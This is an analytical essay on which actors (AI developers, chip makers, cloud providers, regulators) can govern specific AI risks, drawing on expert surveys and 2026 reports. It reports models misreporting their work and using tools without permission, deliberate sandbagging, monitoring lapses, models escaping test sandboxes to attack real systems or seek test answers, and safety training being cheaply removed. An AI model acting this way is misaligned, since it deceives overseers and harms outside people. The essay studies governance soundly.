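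Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and enough of them chose the median itself. They give this second threshold as more than 60% in their account of the methods but more than 50% in their supplement. Suppose that out of 100 experts, 55 give a developer a 4, 20 give it a 3, 20 give it a 5 and 5 give it a 2. The median is 4 and 95% are within a point of it, so this is a consensus under the 50% threshold but not the 60% one. Under either threshold, a "consensus" can include some experts who think the developer is moderately responsible and others who think it is primarily responsible.

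The experts agreed most at the top of the scale, reaching consensus in 81% of cases where an actor's median vulnerability was 5, compared with 14% where it was 3. The consensus rule makes agreement harder to reach at 5, because only ratings of 4 and 5 count as close to 5, while 2, 3 and 4 all count as close to 3. So the agreement about who is most exposed is probably real, though not entirely independent, since experts who have seen the panel's ratings may drift towards them.

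The experts gave general-purpose developers a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and gave governance actors the same for most. Affected stakeholders mostly received 2 or 3, and the experts rated users moderately responsible at most. Infrastructure providers received comparatively low ratings, though the case that they have leverage is stronger than these ratings suggest.

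Vulnerability was almost the reverse of responsibility. Users and affected stakeholders had medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and developers typically had 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Infrastructure providers were the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks and exceptions including environmental harm and attacks on AI systems. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and medicine have a similar gap between those exposed and those responsible, but narrow it with binding standards, enforcement and liability. Without these, the actors the panel held most responsible for AI risks may have little reason to act.

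Some experts disagreed. One argued that users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers of general-purpose AI, because a knife maker held responsible for stabbings would end up selling blunt knives. The same expert could not see how infrastructure providers could be responsible for anything without giving up their customers' privacy. Another expert thought these providers had a good deal of responsibility, because cloud companies influence which models are available, and many smaller developers turn on the cloud company's bias detection and trust it.

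### What a responsibility rating hides

These two experts may not disagree about the facts. One was mainly concerned with what infrastructure providers may legitimately do, and the other with what they are able to do. The study could not separate these opinions because it asked for a single rating that combined obligation, capability and causal influence, a limitation that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.

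This is a serious flaw for sorting risks by leverage, because an actor with a strong duty and no means of fulfilling it could get the same rating as one with excellent means and no duty. The experts' comments also suggest that they were rating different things. One considered ability, giving affected stakeholders a low rating because they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Another considered duty, giving governments a high rating because "it ultimately falls on them to protect the public". A third held developers responsible because they decide how a model is designed, which is partly about ability and partly about cause.

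Even "causal influence" has two meanings in the study. In the introduction, actors have it if their failure to act allows the harm to happen, but the definition given with the results is how much an actor causes or contributes to the harm. For example, a bank that could have held the transfer in a cloned-voice fraud has causal influence in the first sense but hardly any in the second.

Saeri and colleagues say that the disagreement over responsibility was largely about values, so more data would not settle it. Disagreement over leverage should be easier to settle, because engineers can test, for example, whether a cloud company is able to detect a particular kind of misuse.

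Some of the actor types are also too broad. "Governance actor" covers both a parliament, which can ban a product, and a standards body, which may only be able to publish advice that companies can ignore. "Infrastructure provider" covers both a cloud company and a supplier of training data. The cloud company might cut off a customer who is misusing a model. The data supplier can't, but it might have removed dangerous material before anyone trained the model. Saeri and colleagues recognise the second problem, which their experts raised in comments.

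The risk categories have the same difficulty. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone attacker with an ordinary AI tool. A developer may have considerable leverage over the lone attacker and almost none over the state, but one rating has to cover both, as well as both hosted and open-weight models.

The list of actors is also incomplete. It omits insurers and attackers. A browser maker would count at best as an affected stakeholder, a group the experts considered among the least responsible, even though browser makers can help prevent break-ins.

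The panel's composition may have influenced the results too. Nearly half of those who gave their type of employer worked at universities. Only 9 worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government, so few panelists would have to take on the responsibility they assigned. That makes them less likely to excuse themselves, but perhaps also less familiar with what developers and governments can do in practice.

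Finally, the study did not cover which measures would work or how easy each risk is to reduce. The experts estimated the severity of each risk with and without "pragmatic mitigations", but not how much of the difference any one actor could bring about.

### What companies say about their own risks

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looks in the public documents of 200 large companies for evidence that actors have noticed the risks experts think they should deal with. The sample was the 100 largest listed companies in the world and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. A language model picked out statements about AI risks from 539 annual reports, policies and similar documents, and people checked the results. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, whether or not it described a response.

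Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the top 1,000, the estimate was 62%.

The companies did not concentrate on the gravest risks. The rank correlation between a risk's severity, as the Delphi panel judged it, and the share of companies acknowledging it was −0.16. A correlation of 1 would mean that companies acknowledged risks in order of severity, 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean the reverse order. The 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.54 to 0.28) because the comparison covers only 23 risks (it excludes harm to AI systems themselves). So there is no good evidence of a relationship, but a weak positive or moderate negative one remains possible. Thirty-five of the top 100 companies acknowledged the severe risks of weapons and cyberattacks, but none acknowledged the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI, or the danger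 of companies and states racing each other.

Companies also did not pay more attention to the risks for which the experts held their type of actor responsible. The panel gave deployers their highest average rating, 4.7, for risks from several AI systems interacting, but only 1 of the 96 deployers in the top 100 acknowledged those risks. Developers are surely better placed than almost anyone else to address misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values, but only 2 of the 13 general-purpose developers (15%) acknowledged it, while 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination.

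Companies were somewhat more likely to mention risks that could hurt them. Among the top 100, each extra point of vulnerability for a company's sector was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that the company acknowledged the risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies free to choose what they report will cover what affects their own finances and neglect harms to everyone else. That would explain why they pay more attention to their vulnerability than to their responsibility.

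The developers' figures support only limited conclusions, however. The sample is small, at thirteen companies, and it was drawn from those listed on stock markets. It therefore leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek, which are among the developers that matter most for misalignment. The study also excluded model cards, the documents in which developers describe an individual model and its tests, although these are a natural place to discuss misalignment. A company may also be working on a risk without mentioning it, or mention it without doing anything. Whether a company acknowledges a risk is therefore weak evidence of its willingness to act, and almost no evidence of its leverage.

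The study does provide useful evidence about the actors. Of the 100 largest companies, 96 were deployers, 53 developed specialised AI, 25 provided infrastructure and 13 developed general-purpose AI. Most companies had more than one role, and Alphabet, which owns Google, had all four. Even a perfect list of risks for deployers would therefore apply to nearly every large company.

### A matrix of risks and actors

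The evidence is against partitioning AI risks by actor, which would give each risk a single governor. For most risks, the Delphi panel gave both general-purpose developers and governance actors responsibility ratings of 4 or 5. Deployers' average ratings were not much lower, ranging from 3.7 for the concentration of power to 4.7 for interacting AI systems. Responsibility ratings are only indirect evidence about leverage, but the cloned-voice fraud, which has several possible governors, supports the same conclusion.

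TASRA is the only one of these schemes that puts each risk in a single category, because it sorts risks using questions about the technology's creator. If it sorted them by who could stop the harm, many risks would belong in several categories.

A matrix with a row for each risk and a column for each actor can record every actor responsible for a risk. MIT's *Responsibility*, a web page from the Delphi team, already presents the panel's ratings this way. A minister can read along a row to find who is responsible for a risk, and a company can read down its column to find the risks it is most responsible for.

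Some of the columns, however, hardly vary between risks. A minister who looked up almost any of the 24 risks would find general-purpose developers and governance actors rated as highly responsible for it. Even if accurate, this doesn't help much in deciding whom to approach, particularly since the minister is already a governance actor. The column for infrastructure providers is more informative. Their average rating was 4.8 for environmental harm, 4.4 for security flaws in AI systems and 3.8 for weapons and cyberattacks, but only 2.4 for discrimination.

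Entries for leverage would probably vary more than entries for responsibility. The matrix would need separate rows for misuse of hosted models and misuse of open-weight models, because a developer's power to prevent misuse differs greatly between the two, even where its responsibility is the same. It would also need regular updates, since another company's open-weight release can quickly make a developer's entry wrong.

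Entries for single actors would also leave out what actors can achieve only together. A minister who read only the separate entries for two rival developers might wrongly conclude that neither was worth approaching. The matrix therefore needs some columns for groups, such as all developers of hosted models.

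## Risks that AI developers can govern

Developers have more options for reducing AI risks than any other actor in the supply chain. Six of these options belong mainly to them.

| What a developer can do | Risks it mainly affects | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the training data and methods | Misalignment, bias, dangerous skills | Every copy of the model, though anyone with the weights can retrain their own copy |
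| Test before release | Misalignment, dangerous skills | Only the faults that the tests bring out |
| Filter and monitor a hosted model | Fraud, cyberattacks and other misuse | Only requests that pass through the developer's machines |
| Secure the weights | Theft of the model | All misuse by thieves, who could otherwise strip out the safeguards |
| Decide whether and how to release | Any harm from use outside the company | Everyone outside the company, but the developer cannot take back published weights |
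| Restrict the model inside the company | Accidents or sabotage by the company's own AI agents | The company's own staff and systems |

A developer has the most leverage over misalignment, what its models do inside the company, and misuse of the models it hosts. Its leverage over misuse drops sharply once it publishes a model's weights.

### Misalignment

A coding assistant might sometimes tell users that it has tested a program when it hasn't. The fault comes from training, so nearly every route to the harm passes through the developer, and coverage is close to 1. Substitution is low, as it is for other accidental faults.

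Developers may not govern these risks effectively, because they can correct only the faults they find. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full range, and would predict behaviour in real use. No study scored highly on predicting real use. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious gaps, not that the danger is unlikely. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which current models have long surpassed.

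Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may have no responsible way to test the most dangerous properties realistically. A developer therefore learns little when tests find nothing, though a test that finds a fault does show what to fix.

OpenAI had results of the second sort in September 2026 and cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become worse in two areas: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't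 quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes use its leverage at some cost to itself, though the cost may have been fairly small. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it still had a new flagship to sell, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zeff also describes the cancellation as a rare case among major developers. The faults made the product worse for paying customers, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold it back. The case would have been a harder test if the faults had harmed only people who weren't customers.

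### Models inside the company

A company's staff can still use a model after its release is cancelled. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, sometimes long before anyone outside has access. Customers cannot refuse a model used only internally, deployers cannot assign a person to check it, and outsiders may not know it exists. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that harm can arise even if a company never offers the model to anyone else.

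Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of them than from customers' use. This makes sense because an agent inside the company may work on the code, the safety research and the training of the next model. The report considers the danger of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could. A model that did this in safety research could leave faults in its successors without doing anything dramatic.

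Anthropic's controls include automated monitors that check records of its agents' actions, filters that block some actions as they happen, reviews of proposed code changes, and sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be closed off from everything else. Only the company can set up these controls, and it has to apply them consistently. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, identifies several lapses. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

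METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of the report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version, which contained material that the public version left out. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted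 any part of it, but it did neither.

If the models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to do great harm, then Anthropic's safeguards have not yet faced a serious test, and the models' safety so far will become less reassuring as they improve. Anthropic's risk ratings have risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later the company's rating was "low". The two reports used different methods, so the change doesn't measure how much the risk grew, but it is what one would expect if limited capability was the main reason the earlier models were safe.

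A developer therefore has high leverage over internal use, in the sense that hardly anyone else has any. It is much less certain how much of the harm its current controls could prevent.

### When tests reached real systems

Testing is one of a developer's main tools, but in 2026 some tests caused problems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

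In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned rather than blaming the configuration error alone. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Other companies' models did similar things. CNN (August 2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (September 2026), in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, reported cases that Meta and Google confirmed. A milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that the model got onto the internet from a test environment with a configuration flaw, without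 causing direct harm. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the model was looking for the answers to the test.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs such tests, and it found that agents in one of its routine evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anyone who runs a test can check that the sandbox is closed, but only the developer can train the model to stop when evidence suggests it has left the sandbox. That training would also help in every later test and in ordinary use.

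These incidents also complicate the problem of realism that Uuk and colleagues raised. The break-ins were more informative because the systems were real, but also more dangerous. Developers can make simulations more convincing, but a model that has learned to treat convincing surroundings as a simulation may act more recklessly on real systems.

### Misuse of hosted models

When a developer hosts a model and blocks an attacker from using it, the benefit depends on how long the attacker must wait for an equally good model without safeguards.

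Open-weight models match the cyberattack capabilities of closed models after about half a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on short hacking tasks and simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

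A developer that hosts its model has the most control over a given kind of misuse when the dangerous skill behind it first appears, and has less as open-weight models catch up. If the developer spends three months after a release improving its filters, half of the period in which they matter most may already have passed.

Attackers won't return to the hosted models to save money either. One long attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. At advertised prices, the same amount of use would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on the network test.

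All of this assumes that nobody steals the weights. A thief with a copy of the newest model would immediately have its full abilities, without any filters. This makes security unusually valuable for a company at the frontier, because attackers have the fewest substitutes for its model.

### After the weights are published

After a developer releases a model's weights, its only remaining safeguards are those it built into the model, and refusals are among the weakest. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after a few repeated requests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, an American government centre, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly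 defended company network. The best American models did much better on average, but the evaluators had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

If an attacker can get past a model's refusals, the developer's best remaining option is to make the model worse at cyberattacks. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

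Moonshot then measured the effect using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. General coding skill probably explains much of the remaining improvement, because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same abilities as writing one. Timing may matter too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start might have achieved more, at least for skills that depend on specialised knowledge.

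Attackers can also choose a different model. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the cuts, Moonshot's open-weight K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5%. The cuts lowered its score by 9.5 points, but attackers could switch to DeepSeek's model, now the best of these options, so the best available score fell by 4.8 points, about half as much. In the model of leverage above, substitution was roughly 0.5. This is only an illustration, since test points don't measure harm, and the last few points might represent the most dangerous attacks.

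Moonshot kept some leverage after publication, but only through steps it took beforehand. It could also have kept the weights private. It first offered the model through its own apps and API, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the cyber risk was also Z.ai's reason for delaying the weights of GLM-5.3. A delay gives browser makers and other defenders time to use a model before attackers can run it without supervision, though it doesn't make the model safer.

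Publishing model weights also benefits defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Reducing a model's hacking skills reduces this benefit along with the harm.

### Developers as the main point of control

The main argument for concentrating on developers is that one fix reaches many uses. If a developer stops its model from making false reports, the correction can reach a bank, a tutoring app and a hospital that use it when they move to the new version. Otherwise each deployer would have to discover the fault separately, and most couldn't retrain the model. The leading developers are also few enough for a regulator with limited staff to get to know them all.

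A developer's mistakes spread as widely as its fixes. This is a reason to watch developers more closely, but hardly a reason to start with deployers instead.

Competition is a more serious problem. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave competitive dynamics (the pressure to release AI systems quickly for strategic or economic advantage) an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating of any risk. A developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and eventually have less influence over how the technology develops. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can resist this pressure. Still, it would be unwise to expect the same restraint from a company that was behind its rivals and short of money, particularly if the fault didn't bother its customers.

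Critics can also object that developers assess themselves. A company chooses its tests, interprets the results and often decides what counts as too dangerous. Between its last two risk reports, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. The new thresholds may be better, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company sets the thresholds it has to meet.

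METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This concern is sensible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

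Brundage and colleagues compare this kind of self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework", and want independent auditors with access to confidential information. Developers have begun to allow some of this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from AI agents inside the companies. The reliance on self-assessment is a good reason to give someone else the power to check developers and overrule them. But even a regulator that distrusts a developer entirely will need that developer to retrain the model, close the accounts or restrict the agents.

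The objection that rivals may not follow is strongest for misuse. If Moonshot cuts hacking skills and DeepSeek doesn't, attackers can use DeepSeek's model. If OpenAI corrects a model that oversteps its instructions, the correction still works in OpenAI's products even if a rival is careless. The rival's own models remain dangerous, however, and one careless company might be enough to cause a catastrophe through loss of control. Each developer can therefore do a lot about misalignment in its own models, but much less about whether a badly misaligned system appears somewhere in the world. It can make that a little less likely by publishing safety methods cheap enough for its rivals to copy.

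## Risks that chip makers and cloud providers can govern

Training a leading model takes a great many chips, so the companies that make those chips or rent them out may have leverage over careless developers that ignore their rivals' safety methods and that nobody else can persuade. They can mostly affect who trains the most capable models and how fast. They can do much less about small or already published models, and almost nothing about harms such as discrimination.

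### Why compute gives leverage

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to produce a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because outsiders can detect it, its owner can withhold it, its quantity is measurable, and few companies supply it.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that draws a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 there were only about 140 data centres of the size class used to train GPT-4.

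Compute is also easier to withhold than information. Anyone who has downloaded a research paper or a model's weights can easily copy them, but a chip can only do so much work at a time, and whoever holds it can disconnect anyone else using it.

Compute is easier to measure than data quality or researchers' talent. It equals the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, at 30% of full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The total is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3 × 8.64 million, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

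TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main kind used for AI, though the market figures date from 2020 to 2023. Controls on high-end AI chips would not affect most computing, because such chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022.

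Cloud providers have more lasting control over chips than chip makers do. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, point out that controls on physical chips can determine where the chips first go, but not directly where buyers send them next. Selling a chip is therefore a little like publishing a model's weights, because the seller loses most of its leverage. A cloud provider keeps the chips and can stop renting them to a customer at any time.

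### Four roles for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks help authorities fight money laundering. It describes four roles for the providers.

**Securing systems.** The cloud provider guards the building, keeps the machines' basic software up to date and separates one customer's work from another's. Customers must protect their own accounts and train their staff. Heim and colleagues expect that if both do this well, they will keep out most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

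**Keeping records.** Cloud providers already record who rents which machines and for how long so they can bill customers. After an accident, these records could help investigators find out who trained or ran the system.

**Verifying claims.** The provider checks what customers say about themselves and their work. For example, a developer might say it is training several small models, which the law doesn't require it to report. The provider could check whether the pattern of use looks more like training one big model.

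A cloud provider can enforce rules by closing an account, slowing it down, or refusing to start a large job until the developer shows that it has notified the government. Providers close accounts routinely. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider usually doesn't know which model a customer is running.

The last two roles depend on knowing who the customer is, which banks call "know your customer". In 2023, a US executive order told the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who use compute on the same scale.

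Such checks need not affect many people. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute to reach the order's main threshold, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would cost at least $100 million. Few customers would spend that much, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, including who ultimately owns the company. But a customer turned away by one provider can try another, so the checks work best if providers share information or follow the same rules.

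### What a provider can see

The table lists what a provider that rents out machines can usually find out about a customer's work.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and log-in locations | Yes, though customers may give false details | Who is renting the machines |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
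| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the job looks like training a large model |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect this | The same, more precisely |
| Code, training data and the model itself | Not normally | What the model is for, and whether anyone has tested it |

Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A model answering the public's questions constantly sends and receives messages over the internet. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise these differences, and Heim and colleagues report that one distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

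That may not be accurate enough for a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the law requires developers to report. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind, it will catch nine or ten of the training runs but also flag about 50 of the other jobs. The researchers also ran most of the test jobs themselves, so real jobs will be more varied, and some customers may try to disguise theirs. Heim and colleagues suggest combining the classifier with customers' own declarations and following up on doubtful cases.

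Confidential computing might eventually let providers check more about customers' work without reading their files. The work runs in a sealed part of the chip, which issues a signed statement that, for example, a certain safety test took place. In April 2026, Ansari judged in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the technique still needed research before regulators could rely on it, partly because it did not yet work across the many chips that train a leading model.

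Cloud companies see more when they sell access to a model than when they rent out bare machines. Amazon and Google both sell such access, and can filter requests much as a developer can. Some companies are also their own compute provider. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so as the provider it would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover internal use, which would close the legal gap but wouldn't make the checker independent.

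### Sorting risks by this lever

Chip makers and cloud providers have the most influence over risks that depend on training the largest models. A cloud provider can stop a company from training a more capable model until the company meets a regulator's conditions, though it can't make a model honest. By limiting supply, they can also slow a race between developers or affect which companies and countries are in it. They also have some influence over the theft of model weights, which are often stored on their hardware.

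Chip makers and cloud providers have much less control over small or published models. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with one graphics chip and $200. No cloud provider would notice a job of that size, and someone who owns the chip doesn't need a provider.

Specialised models can also need little computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, around a hundredth of the number for GPT-4. For this reason, the 2023 US order set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. A lower threshold covers more dangerous models, but also more harmless research.

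Compute providers can do almost nothing about discrimination and overreliance. A biased loan model and a fair one can use the same chips for the same number of hours, and providers can't tell from a data centre's records that a student has stopped checking a tutoring app's answers. Cloud companies offer bias-detection tools, but these help only the customers who choose to use them.

Environmental harm is the exception, because the cloud provider causes much of it directly. The provider decides where to build, how to cool the machines and what power to buy, and the chip maker influences how much energy each operation takes. Coverage is high, since most of the electricity that large models use passes through data centres. Substitution depends on the remedy. Cutting the energy each job needs gives customers no reason to switch providers, but if a provider refuses to build a new data centre,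 a rival may build one instead.

Outsiders need energy figures to judge providers' performance. Heim and colleagues note that the EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance, including use of renewable energy and waste heat. But Ansari (2026) found in *Beyond Training* that none of the major AI services examined reported the energy used by each request. A bank that wanted to choose the most energy-efficient model would therefore have trouble comparing the options.

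### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The US has also proposed rules to restrict these cloud services, according to Ansari's hardware study.

Such a rule could slow developers considerably. Suppose that Chinese developers of open-weight models each release a major model every six months, and that losing access to rented chips would double the time between releases to a year.

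Open-weight models have recently matched closed models' hacking abilities after about six months. If every open-weight developer took six months longer, defenders such as browser makers might have around twice as long to prepare. A rule that slowed down only one developer would achieve far less, since attackers could switch to another's model.

Still, a delay would not affect models that people have already downloaded. A rule like this also limits how much compute a company gets, whatever the company uses it for. Developers would have less for safety research as well as for new abilities, and defenders who use their models would have to wait too.

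### Training thresholds

Regulators often use training compute to decide which models deserve attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which triggers extra duties for its developer. The 10,000-chip training run described above would exceed this threshold. A compute threshold is attractive because a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model, and because most developers never come near it.

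But developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Ansari's inference study, *Beyond Training*, estimates that the compute needed falls by roughly a factor of three a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today will take a tenth as many in just over two years. A model with that ability will then be below the threshold but no less dangerous. Meanwhile, as companies buy more compute, more of them will train models above the threshold, including some whose abilities are no longer unusual.

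Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency helps the leaders too. As long as more compute produces better models, the few companies with the most chips will still build the best ones, and regulators can reach those companies. This is a good answer for risks that appear first at the frontier, but a weaker one for an ability that is dangerous in itself, such as designing a virus, because the designs don't become safer when somebody else trains a better model. They suggest using the compute that governments can control to build defences against models they can't control, which might help if the defences are ready in time.

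Another problem is that a model can gain abilities after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes several ways this happens. An "inference gain" comes from letting the model think for longer or try a problem many times. A "systems gain" comes from building the model into a larger system with tools or several cooperating agents. An "asset gain" comes from combining the model with something its developer didn't have, such as a government's secret data. In one of the paper's examples, a small open-weight model matched larger reasoning models after researchers had it combine many attempts at an answer.

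None of this counts towards a training threshold. But it weakens thresholds more than it weakens governance by cloud providers, because a model needs more compute to think for longer. Somebody who wants thousands of copies of a model to work on a problem for a week will probably have to rent the machines, and the provider can see the size of the job. Goemans and colleagues therefore include cloud governance among the approaches that could supplement checks on the model itself. It would do less about gains from the system built around a model, since a clever arrangement of tools may need little extra compute, and anyone can copy it once they know how it works.

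Thresholds also rely on developers to report their compute honestly. According to Ansari's hardware study, the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to verify companies' reported compute figures as of April 2026. Cloud providers' records could help verify those figures even if the threshold were badly chosen.

### What is ready to use

Ansari's two studies each rate 20 ways of governing compute by how close they are to use. The hardware study covers chips and data centres. Governments can already restrict exports, inspect buildings, and have cloud providers keep records and cut off customers. Checking where a chip is may soon be possible. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Chip makers and governments lose track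 of where chips go after a sale, and this check could let them detect when a buyer has moved chips to a forbidden country.

The tools that rival countries would most need for a treaty are the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count operations, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip unless someone renews its licence. Ansari expects these to take six to eight years or more to develop and install widely, which means 2032 at the earliest. But governments can insist on them only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this concentration could end between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they suggest the hardware could easily arrive too late, and it can't help with a danger that appears in the next year or two.

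The inference study, which covers models in use, is more encouraging about existing products. Major companies already sell products that could serve as a foundation for 15 of the 20 mechanisms, including usage records, output filters, rate limits and procedures for suspending a customer, though these products might not satisfy a regulator. Ansari also assessed how well each mechanism would work against adversaries with different abilities and positions. Thirteen of the 20 were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against the most capable users.

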